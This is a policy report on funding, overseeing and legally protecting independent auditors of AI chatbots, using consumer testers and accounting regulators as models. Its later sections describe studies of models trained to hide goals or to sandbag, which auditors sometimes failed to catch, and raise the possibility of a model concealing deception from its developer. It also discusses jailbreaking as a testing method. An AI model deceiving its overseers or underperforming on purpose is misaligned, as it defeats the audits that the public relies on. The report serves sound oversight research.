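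A tester who asks each chatbot 1,000 questions on one subject can usually tell one that gives dangerous answers 4% of the time from one that does so 2% of the time. Telling 3% from 2% takes nearly 4,000 questions for each chatbot.

No matter how many questions testers ask through an ordinary account, they can't find out whether the developer ignored a pharmacist's complaint or what its unreleased models can do.

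### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, takes no advertising. Its shoppers anonymously buy the products it rates at full price. Its revenue is well over $200 million a year, mostly from subscriptions, with much less from donations and grants. It also earns commissions when readers buy through links on its website.

For decades Consumer Reports barred manufacturers from using its ratings in advertisements. It now sells licences for a "CR Recommended" mark, which gives it a small financial reason to recommend products. The risk of bias seems modest, because no single manufacturer supplies much of its income.

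In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its staff used only ordinary accounts to try to copy a person's voice from a publicly available recording. Four of the products had no technical safeguard to check that the speaker had agreed.

Later that year, it worked with other groups to study prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers looked up the same items at the same time, and some saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. Instacart said the differences came from random price tests and did not depend on who the shopper was. It ended the tests within weeks, a much quicker response than most outside evaluations of frontier models have received, perhaps because shoppers could see at once what the price differences cost them.

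An independent tester can still run a test badly. In 2007, Consumer Reports withdrew a report in which most of the infant car seats failed. An outside laboratory was supposed to simulate a side impact at 38 miles per hour, but the government's road safety regulator found that the test matched a crash at more than 70. The regulator could discover this because it could repeat the tests in its own laboratories. A charity that tests chatbots could make errors that are just as easy to miss, so it should publish enough of its method for others to repeat the work.

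### Stiftung Warentest

Germany funded a product tester, Stiftung Warentest, and later gave up its financial hold over it. The federal parliament founded Stiftung Warentest in 1964 to give consumers impartial information. Its magazines carry no advertising, and the federal government used to pay it a yearly grant to make up for the lost income. In the decade to 2023, the highest yearly grant was €5.5 million.

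Stiftung Warentest built up an endowment, partly with federal money. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), the endowment has reached its full size of €180 million, and the 2023 grant was the last.

| Source of income, 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two magazines, *test* and *Finanztest* | €37.2 million | 57.7% |
| Paid content on its website | €8.3 million | 12.9% |
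| Investments | €6.9 million | 10.7% |
| Licences to advertise with its logo | €5.7 million | 8.9% |
| Books | €4.7 million | 7.3% |
| Federal grant | €0.5 million | 0.8% |
| Other | €1.1 million | 1.7% |

Sales of *test* fell from 438,000 copies an issue in 2014 to 312,000 in 2023. The endowment's investments turned what would have been a €3.1 million loss for the foundation in 2023 into a €3.7 million surplus. The foundation could probably survive a few bad years for its magazines without asking the government for help. Under its statutes, it may spend its money only on its charitable purposes (Stiftung Warentest, 2016).

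The foundation buys samples anonymously in shops and pays independent laboratories to test them. It sends manufacturers the test plan, and later the measurements, before it publishes its verdict. Manufacturers can then point out errors but have no control over the grade. An AI tester could copy most of this procedure, but should hold back the questions until the test is over so that the developer can't adjust the chatbot to suit them.

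Two of the foundation's other practices would suit AI well. For electronics, which change quickly, it tests many products continuously and posts results online soon after each test. It also shares laboratory costs with consumer organisations in other countries, so they can together cover more of the market. The same few chatbots are sold nearly everywhere, so consumer groups in ten countries could split the cost of testing them, and each could check the answers in its own language.

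The logo licences create a small conflict of interest, because companies are more likely to want one for a product with a good grade. The foundation keeps some distance from the sales. Under its *Allgemeine Vertragsbedingungen* (2020), RAL, a separate non-profit company, sells the licences only after the foundation has published the result.

The bigger problem with subscriber funding is that people who don't subscribe can't see the results. News coverage partly makes up for this. The foundation counted about 30,000 print and online articles about its work in 2023, and 74% of Germans surveyed that year said they had great or very great trust in it. A charity testing chatbots could publish its safety findings for free and charge for detailed advice on which product to buy.

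### Universities

A university already has pharmacists, lawyers and statisticians, and its students can do a lot of checking cheaply, as the student investigators did for New York City's hiring-algorithm law. But universities are poorly suited to repeating an audit, because journal editors prefer new methods to another round of the same test, and the student who built the software eventually graduates.

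Some universities have repeated their work anyway. Since 2023, researchers led by a team at Stanford have scored AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the criteria. They score what companies publish and don't test the models.

Another university project, Chatbot Arena, became a business. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. The founders formed a company, LMArena, in 2025, raised $100 million from investors within weeks, and began selling evaluations to AI developers.

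*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published that April by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gets a flattering result, partly by luck. LMArena disputed some of the findings. The site already depended on developers to supply models, and it now depends on them for revenue too.

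### How AI evaluators raise money

METR is funded by donations and a small contract to give the European AI Office technical help. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. Its earlier policy, which Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, was to accept donations from these employees if they made up less than half its funding and the donors weren't senior decision-makers.

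METR uses a lot of free model access from developers. Barnes, METR's founder, acknowledged that this creates a conflicting incentive. The free use in the Hugging Face investigation was worth $400,000.

METR had an income of $13.6 million in 2024, almost all of it from donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The $5.4 million left over from that year would have covered about eight more months of spending at the same rate.

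AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its planned $13 million when it launched in January 2026. It develops auditing standards and tools and runs pilots, such as its test of a Google model, but Fortune reported that it doesn't want to conduct audits itself. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor provides most of its money and that five AI companies have offered it free use of their models. Two of its donors have an interest in how AI auditing develops, since AIUC sells certification and insurance and Fathom promotes licensed private auditors.

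Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks and tracks trends in AI, accepts paid work from developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among its clients. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant would, and says it cares deeply about being free to state what it believes, whoever pays. It prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, such as when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

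OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. OpenAI may have earned the score honestly, but many outsiders had assumed that no developer had seen the questions.

Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and chip companies, reasoning that the shares will rise in the same circumstances that make its work most important. That may be sensible for a research group, but an auditor couldn't easily defend it, because a harsh report might reduce the value of the auditor's own investments.

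Money is available for this kind of work. Epoch received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and red teaming, had obtained commitments of over $30 million during 2025. Palisade Research, a smaller group that studies dangerous behaviour by AI agents, spent about $1.5 million in one year, according to accounts reproduced by Siviq.

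### A budget for testing eight models

Suppose a charity tests eight chatbots every three months. In each round, it asks every chatbot 1,000 questions on each of four subjects: medicine, money, law and children's safety. It also gives every chatbot 500 practical tasks, such as cancelling an order or filling in a form. Over a year, this produces 128,000 answers and 16,000 attempted tasks.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
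|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people at an average salary of $200,000, plus 25% for benefits and payroll taxes | $1,500,000 |
| Office and administration | 15% of staff costs | $225,000 |
| Model usage and accounts | List prices; no free credits | $107,000 |
| Outside experts | $100 an hour to write questions and check answers | $206,000 |
| Legal cover | 160 hours of advice at $600 an hour, and $50,000 for insurance | $146,000 |
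| Publication | Website, design, translation and public data | $120,000 |
| Backcheck | A university repeats 20% of the tests for a fixed fee | $100,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of everything above | $240,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $2.6 million** |

The salary assumption comes from METR's 2024 filing, in which the technical staff listed earned between about $145,000 and $244,000 from METR. Some also received pay from a related organisation, and pay in the field has probably risen since. As a rough check on the total, AVERI's planned spending works out at about $460,000 per employee per year across all costs, which would come to $2.8 million for a team of six.

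For model usage, the budget assumes that each answer uses 3,000 tokens (the fragments of text that developers charge for) at $25 per million, or 7.5 cents. The 128,000 answers then cost $9,600, and grading them with a second model costs the same again. The practical tasks cost more. Researchers at Princeton reported in 2025 that 21,730 runs of AI agents for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard had cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 16,000 tasks cost about $29,400. The budget doubles all these sums to allow for trial runs and mistakes, then adds $9,600 for five ordinary $20-a-month accounts with each chatbot.

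The experts write 4,000 questions for the first round and replace a quarter of them in each later round, at ten minutes per question. That costs about $117,000. Two experts also check each answer in a random 5% sample, and another 2% that the grading model flags as dangerous. Each expert spends three minutes per answer, and these checks cost about $90,000. Human checks matter because the grading model could make the same mistakes as the chatbots. If it treated the wrong dose as correct, it would pass every answer that recommended that dose.

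The programme costs about $83,000 per chatbot per round, much less than even an AAL-1 audit, which costs at least $300,000. It also provides much less assurance, because nobody looks inside the company. The estimate is most uncertain for practical tasks, since long ones can use far more computing power. If each task cost ten times as much, the total would rise to about $3.2 million.

Free credits would save the charity very little, because usage and accounts make up only 4% of its budget. It can afford to pay list prices and owe the developers nothing. METR can't do this as easily, because its investigations use much more computing power and sometimes need models that aren't on sale.

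### Donors, small teams and short grants

An organisation that refuses developers' money can still have financial ties to them through its donors. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists two of the three organisations among its supporters, and Epoch lists all three. The ban on gifts from developers' employees on METR's funding page doesn't mention investors.

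These donors evidently want more than a good return, since they pay for work that could embarrass the companies they invested in. A donor's stake in one developer is a bigger concern when the tester ranks several. If an Anthropic investor pays for a comparison that puts Claude first, readers will wonder whether the money influenced the result, even if the work is faultless. A charity could reduce this suspicion by publishing its donors' known holdings and capping each donor's gifts.

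An organization with many donors can still depend on one of them. Epoch reports amounts for roughly $50 million in grants, and about 96% of that money came from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient stopped giving, the other donors couldn't make up the difference.

Social ties are harder to manage. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who now runs an organisation called Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. METR's 2024 filing lists Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, as one of its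 directors.

Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, and METR deserves credit for disclosing its own. They matter less for the ibuprofen test, because a consumer charity could hire pharmacists with no ties to AI companies.

Gyges also thinks METR has too few people to be a serious check on Anthropic. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and six employees now have extensive access at Anthropic. If all six are technical, Anthropic alone takes up nearly a quarter of the technical staff. Barnes said that METR was competing with the developers for staff and that its fundraising limited how many it could hire.

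A charity with six employees would be even more fragile. If its two engineers left for better-paid jobs, it might miss a round of audits, and the gap in the results would make it harder to tell when a chatbot got worse.

Long-term funding would help a testing organisation keep its staff. Coefficient Giving has supported Epoch since 2022, but through separate grants. An organisation that must renew its funding every year or two has reason to start new projects to attract donors, even though a testing programme is valuable mainly because it repeats the same tests.

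Subscriptions could replace some of the grants. At $40 a year, about 66,000 subscribers would cover the whole budget. Stiftung Warentest had 109,000 paying online customers at the end of 2023, but they were also paying for tests of mattresses and vacuum cleaners, so a magazine about chatbots alone would probably not attract enough subscribers. An established consumer organisation could add AI to what it already tests and would need less outside money.

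An endowment would be the most secure arrangement. Stiftung Warentest earned about 3.3% on its investments in 2023, and at that rate the auditing charity would need about $80 million to pay for its tests indefinitely. Coefficient Giving has already given Epoch more than half that amount.

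## Who checks the auditors

An auditor can do careless work no matter who pays it, and the people who rely on its reports will rarely notice. A parent who can't test a chatbot's dosing advice also can't tell whether the auditor tested it properly. An oversight body can check on the parent's behalf, and it has six main tools.

| Tool | What the overseer would do in the ibuprofen case | Weak point |
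|---|---|---|
| Admission | Check that the auditor employs people who understand children's doses and AI testing | Qualified people can still cut corners |
| Standards | Set a minimum number of questions and require a record of the model version | Auditors can follow a weak rule to the letter |
| Inspection | Read the auditor's files after the audit | Tidy files can contain wrong answers |
| Backcheck | Have a second team repeat some of the questions | Both teams can overlook the same fault |
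| Published discipline | Name the auditor and describe what it did wrong | A developer may not mind hiring a careless auditor |
| Loss of licence | Stop the auditor from working | An overseer may hesitate if there are few other auditors |

### How the US accounting watchdog works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) uses most of these tools on the firms that audit listed companies. Under SEC supervision, it registers the firms, writes auditing standards, inspects finished audits and punishes firms for bad ones.

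The audited companies pay for this. The board takes its yearly budget, subtracts the fees it collects from audit firms, and divides the rest among listed companies, investment funds and brokers above a certain size, according to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. For most listed companies, the threshold is an average US market value of $75 million. Refusing to pay is illegal. The levy for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which brokers pay $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). The levy pays for the inspectors, while each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

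The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. In 2025, its inspectors reviewed parts of more than 880 audits at more than 200 firms, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech by a PCAOB board member. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors picked 48 of Deloitte's audits mainly because of the risks involved and 12 at random, and a team studying current topics picked another four. Inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the most difficult part.

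In three of the 64 audits, the inspectors decided that Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In one of the three, Deloitte had tested too small a sample of the revenue from one of the company's business units. The report identifies the company only as "Issuer A", so its shareholders can't tell that the audit they relied on was weak.

Such a finding doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its books. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges measured the pollution again. An inspector using the PCAOB's method on the ibuprofen audit would read the auditor's spreadsheets but would not query the chatbot.

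The board also publishes its criticisms of a firm's internal quality control only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems within 12 months. PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* argues that the chance to keep criticism private gives firms a reason to improve. That may well be true, but customers could rely on a badly run auditor for a year without knowing it.

### What the deficiency rates show

The PCAOB's main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

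| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its result. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Firms can contest a draft report in private, and the board or the SEC can then remove findings. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC did so, but admits that this is speculation.

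Inspection results for BDO and Grant Thornton also improved a great deal, which could mean that their audits got better or that inspectors became more lenient. Outsiders can't tell which because the law keeps the drafts secret. An overseer for AI could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it dropped, and why.

The rates also depend on which audits the inspectors pick. None of the 24 Deloitte audits they chose at random in 2024 and 2025 had a serious deficiency, but with so few audits, the true rate could be as high as 12%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that regulators around the world found at least one problem in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022.

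### Fines, budget cuts and a new board

The PCAOB's fines for bad audits came to $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The board imposed more than 98% of that before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July. The median fine for a firm was $175,000, far too little to outweigh the profit from a large client. Losing registration is a much more serious threat, and about one in five of the 27 firms the board punished lost theirs, some only temporarily.

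In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000. In May, the Financial Times reported that the PCAOB was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff (quoted in Going Concern, *Friday Footnotes*, 2026). The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

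A compulsory levy stops companies from withholding money from their auditors' overseer, but whoever approves the budget can still weaken the overseer. Brundage and colleagues like the PCAOB model partly because a private body can pay more than a government agency. The SEC's cuts to PCAOB pay show that this advantage can disappear quickly.

Logothetis also wants inspectors to focus on each firm's own quality system and use reviews of individual audits mainly to confirm their findings. Logothetis said in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) that this could lead to more reviews of individual audits. The board member who gave the May speech was more cautious, because these reviews may have improved auditing the most.

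### Does inspection improve audits?

Most research suggests that inspecting auditors improves their work. Some countries used to keep out inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) therefore compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, looking at foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. After inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

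Investors' trust doesn't prove accuracy, and countries that block inspectors may differ from those that don't in other ways. The two studies also can't separate the effect of reading files from the effect of possible punishment. But they use different kinds of evidence and support the same conclusion.

Inspections work less well if auditors know which files inspectors will ask for. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections, and KPMG staff revised some of their work before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

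### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that it had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. European law required a private certifier to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP had hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this.

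TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never tested the implants or looked at PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before the visits. One patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was also responsible. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act if they saw signs of a problem. The patient who had brought that case in Germany lost. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

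European rules now require certifiers of such devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. An AI auditor also needs to test without the developer knowing, since a developer that recognises the auditor's account could give it a safer chatbot than parents get.

### The Jensen Farms melons

In 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. In late July, just before the first known illness, an auditor spent about four hours at the farm's packing plant and gave it 96%, a "superior" rating. Jensen Farms had hired the audit company PrimusLabs, which subcontracted the audit.

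The auditor recorded that the farm was washing its melons without disinfectant but took off no points, because the audit scheme didn't require disinfectant. Federal investigators later found listeria in the packing plant, on equipment that was hard to clean.

The two brothers who owned the farm pleaded guilty to selling contaminated food and received five years' probation, including six months' home detention. Families also sued PrimusLabs, but most of the cases settled, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent.

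An overseer reading the auditor's file on Jensen Farms could have seen that the disinfectant was missing and tightened the standard. At PIP, the company had hidden the fault, so the auditor's file showed no problem and someone had to open an implant to find it.

### What exists for AI auditors

AI auditing has some standards and the beginnings of a system for admitting auditors. California will be able to remove auditors from its register, but nobody yet routinely inspects finished audits of frontier models.

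The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. A reader of an ibuprofen audit that met AEF-1 might learn that the developer had withheld its complaint logs, but still wouldn't know whether the auditor had asked sensible questions. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to check whether published assessments meet the standard.

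The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) also gives guidance to outside evaluators. Government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU produced it through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guidance may improve evaluators' methods, but they hold no licence that they could lose for ignoring it.

Accreditation through international standards bodies is more formal. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks certifiers and laboratories against rules from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO 42006 sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO 42001. Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO 42001 in January 2025.

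That certificate covers Anthropic's procedures, not the quality of Claude's answers about ibuprofen. TÜV Rheinland also had official approval and concentrated on a quality system. ISO 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, would fit the ibuprofen test better. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods work and to compare its results with those of other laboratories. However, someone would first have to settle on a method for testing chatbots.

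Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would accredit AI auditors, check their work and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. It could also fine them or refer them for prosecution. A government would approve the body's standards. To make the body harder for any one group to control, they suggest that it have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments help choose the board. Accreditation would start with a basic level, and auditors could add specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under supervision.

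A body that oversees AI auditors could be small. The PCAOB has to sample because there are thousands of audits, but if six AI developers each had one $1 million audit a year, the overseer could inspect them all. Repeating a fifth of the audit work would cost about $1.2 million. Fifteen inspectors would cost $6.9 million, at the $460,000 per employee that AVERI planned to spend. The total of about $8 million is less than 3% of the PCAOB's levy.

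### Can anyone inspect a frontier evaluation?

Finding those 15 inspectors may be harder than paying them. The field is so small that anyone able to judge METR's work on sabotage has probably worked with METR or might like to. Cooling-off rules would shrink the pool of candidates further. Inspectors with less expertise might check only that the paperwork was complete.

An inspector who doesn't understand AI research could still catch many errors, such as an auditor testing the wrong version of a chatbot, or a report claiming 1,000 questions when the file contains 100. Similarly, someone who isn't an accountant could notice that the auditor's sample for Issuer A was too small. But an inspector also has to judge whether a test measured the right thing, and for frontier risks this is where the shortage of experts matters most.

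One option, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is for a second auditor with the same access to recheck the first auditor's work. When the result is a judgement rather than a count, the overseer can give two teams the same evidence and keep them apart until both have finished.

Agreement between two audit teams can be misleading. Suppose both review the same 100 safety claims and each accepts 80. If they chose at random which ones to accept, they would still agree on about 68 claims. If they actually agree on 84, that is half of the possible agreement beyond chance: (84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.5, a figure called Cohen's kappa. Frontier developers don't make 100 comparable claims a year, so the teams would need to practise on old cases. The teams could also agree because they both miss the same problems.

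An auditor can publish its code, marking rules and retired questions so that people outside the small group of experts, such as pharmacists and statisticians, can look for mistakes. This works well for audits of medical advice but badly for tests about biological weapons, where the questions themselves may be dangerous.

An overseer can test an auditor directly by having someone build a model with known faults and seeing how many the auditor finds. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers led by the AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform on purpose, and the team looking for those models could not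 reliably identify them. An overseer can therefore learn something about an auditor's skill without being a better auditor, as long as someone else can build the faults.

The overseer can also use the results to estimate how much an auditor misses in real work. If an auditor finds eight of ten planted faults and 12 genuine ones, a simple estimate is that there are 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 genuine faults, of which three remain hidden. This assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to find as the genuine ones. That may not hold for a model that has learned to deceive its developer, because it may hide the deception better than any fault the overseer knows how to plant.

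Auditors also shouldn't know when they are being tested this way. In 1985, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control reported that drug-testing laboratories made many more mistakes on test samples disguised as patients' samples than on samples they knew were tests. For AI, the developer would have to connect the auditor's account to the faulty chatbot without telling the auditor, and the overseer would have to reveal the test before the auditor published anything.

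If an auditor does badly, the overseer could limit its accreditation to subjects in which it finds most of the planted faults, instead of banning it. An auditor that was good at checking medical advice but poor at detecting sabotage could then keep doing the ibuprofen audit.

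## Legal protection for testing without permission

An auditor sometimes has to test a chatbot without the developer's knowledge. The ibuprofen questions are harmless, but a tester who automates them or tries to trick the chatbot into giving a dangerous answer may break the developer's rules. Some tests might also violate hacking, copyright or criminal law.

| Risk in the United States | Who can act | Plain dosing questions | Attempts to defeat the safeguards |
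|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service | Developer | Mainly if the tester automates the app | Likely |
| Closed account | Developer | Possible | More likely |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Developer or prosecutors | Very unlikely | Unlikely with a valid account, less clear after a ban |
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Developer, or prosecutors in some cases | Very unlikely | Unlikely, though officials disagree about one technique |
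| Laws on illegal material | Prosecutors | None | Serious if the model might produce images of child abuse |

### Terms of service and closed accounts

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company agrees to a contract that may restrict testing. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures or rate limits, and Anthropic's usage policy banned jailbreaking (wording a request to get past a model's safeguards) without the company's approval. A parent's honest question about ibuprofen breaks neither rule, but a tester who poses as a hurried nurse to get a model to recommend an overdose might break both.

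A developer could sue over this, but it would struggle to show much of a loss. At the 7.5 cents per answer assumed in the charity's budget, 1,000 answers cost $75, which a tester using the paid interface has already paid. The developer could close the tester's account more quickly, without going to court.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were. In one public case, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of film scenes, and Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too, without a refund.

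By contrast, the jailbreaking study *MasterKey* tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no suspensions. It left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts.

A ban does more damage to a routine audit than to a single paper, because a missed round leaves a gap in the results. Longpre and colleagues report that fear of a ban also gives researchers an incentive to choose milder tests, such as text instead of images, which steers them away from some of the most serious faults. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with people who do this work, and they note that it excludes anyone who was deterred from starting.

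### Hacking law after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue, but they usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Some courts used to apply the Act to people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. Under that reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime.

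The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. This broke his department's rules, but the court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database. Under the court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot access a computer system, or a particular area within it.

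A tester with a valid account is authorized to use the system, so asking a forbidden question looks like a breach of contract rather than hacking. The law is less clear after a ban. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. The later *Van Buren* decision left open whether a written prohibition can end authorized access or whether only a technical barrier can. A banned tester who opens a new account therefore takes a bigger risk than one who breaks a rule on the original account.

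Even if testing a model without permission isn't hacking, it can still breach a contract. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 an appeals court held that this probably wasn't hacking. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. hiQ's business was built on copied data, which made it a much more attractive target for a lawsuit than a charity that asks a model a thousand questions about ibuprofen.

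### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be working only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the findings mainly to promote security or safety.

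The policy applies only to the department's lawyers, so companies can still sue. The Act gives them that right, and only Congress can remove it. State prosecutors don't have to follow the policy, and a later attorney general could withdraw it.

The policy also covers only security research. A chatbot that reveals another customer's medical records has a security flaw, but a prosecutor might not say the same of one that recommends too much ibuprofen, even though that fault is dangerous. The tester in the ibuprofen case needs the policy less, because asking a question through a valid account probably isn't a crime after *Van Buren*.

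### The refused copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures, such as the encryption on a film disc, that control access to copyrighted works. Software can be copyrighted too, so AI researchers feared the ban might cover jailbreaks. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for one to allow research into bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted to extend it to other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research.

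The Office recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. But the reasons, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), help testers more than the refusal hurts them. The Office looked at three obstacles that researchers face:

- **Accounts.** Logging in with valid details isn't circumvention, even if the tester opened the account after a ban. Most district courts that have considered similar cases agree.
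- **Rate limits.** A tester who waits between questions to stay under the limit is complying with it.
- **Safeguards.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training don't lock up a copyrighted work, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets past them. The system handles a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other.

The Copyright Office concluded that the research probably didn't infringe copyright and that section 1201 probably didn't apply to it. An exemption might have done harm by implying that any research outside it was illegal. Companies held researchers back by controlling their own platforms through terms of service and account bans, which a copyright exemption couldn't change. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, said that refusing the exemption was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research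 Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on exemptions, disagreed in part. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention. This could affect auditors, who might want those instructions to find out why a chatbot gives bad advice.

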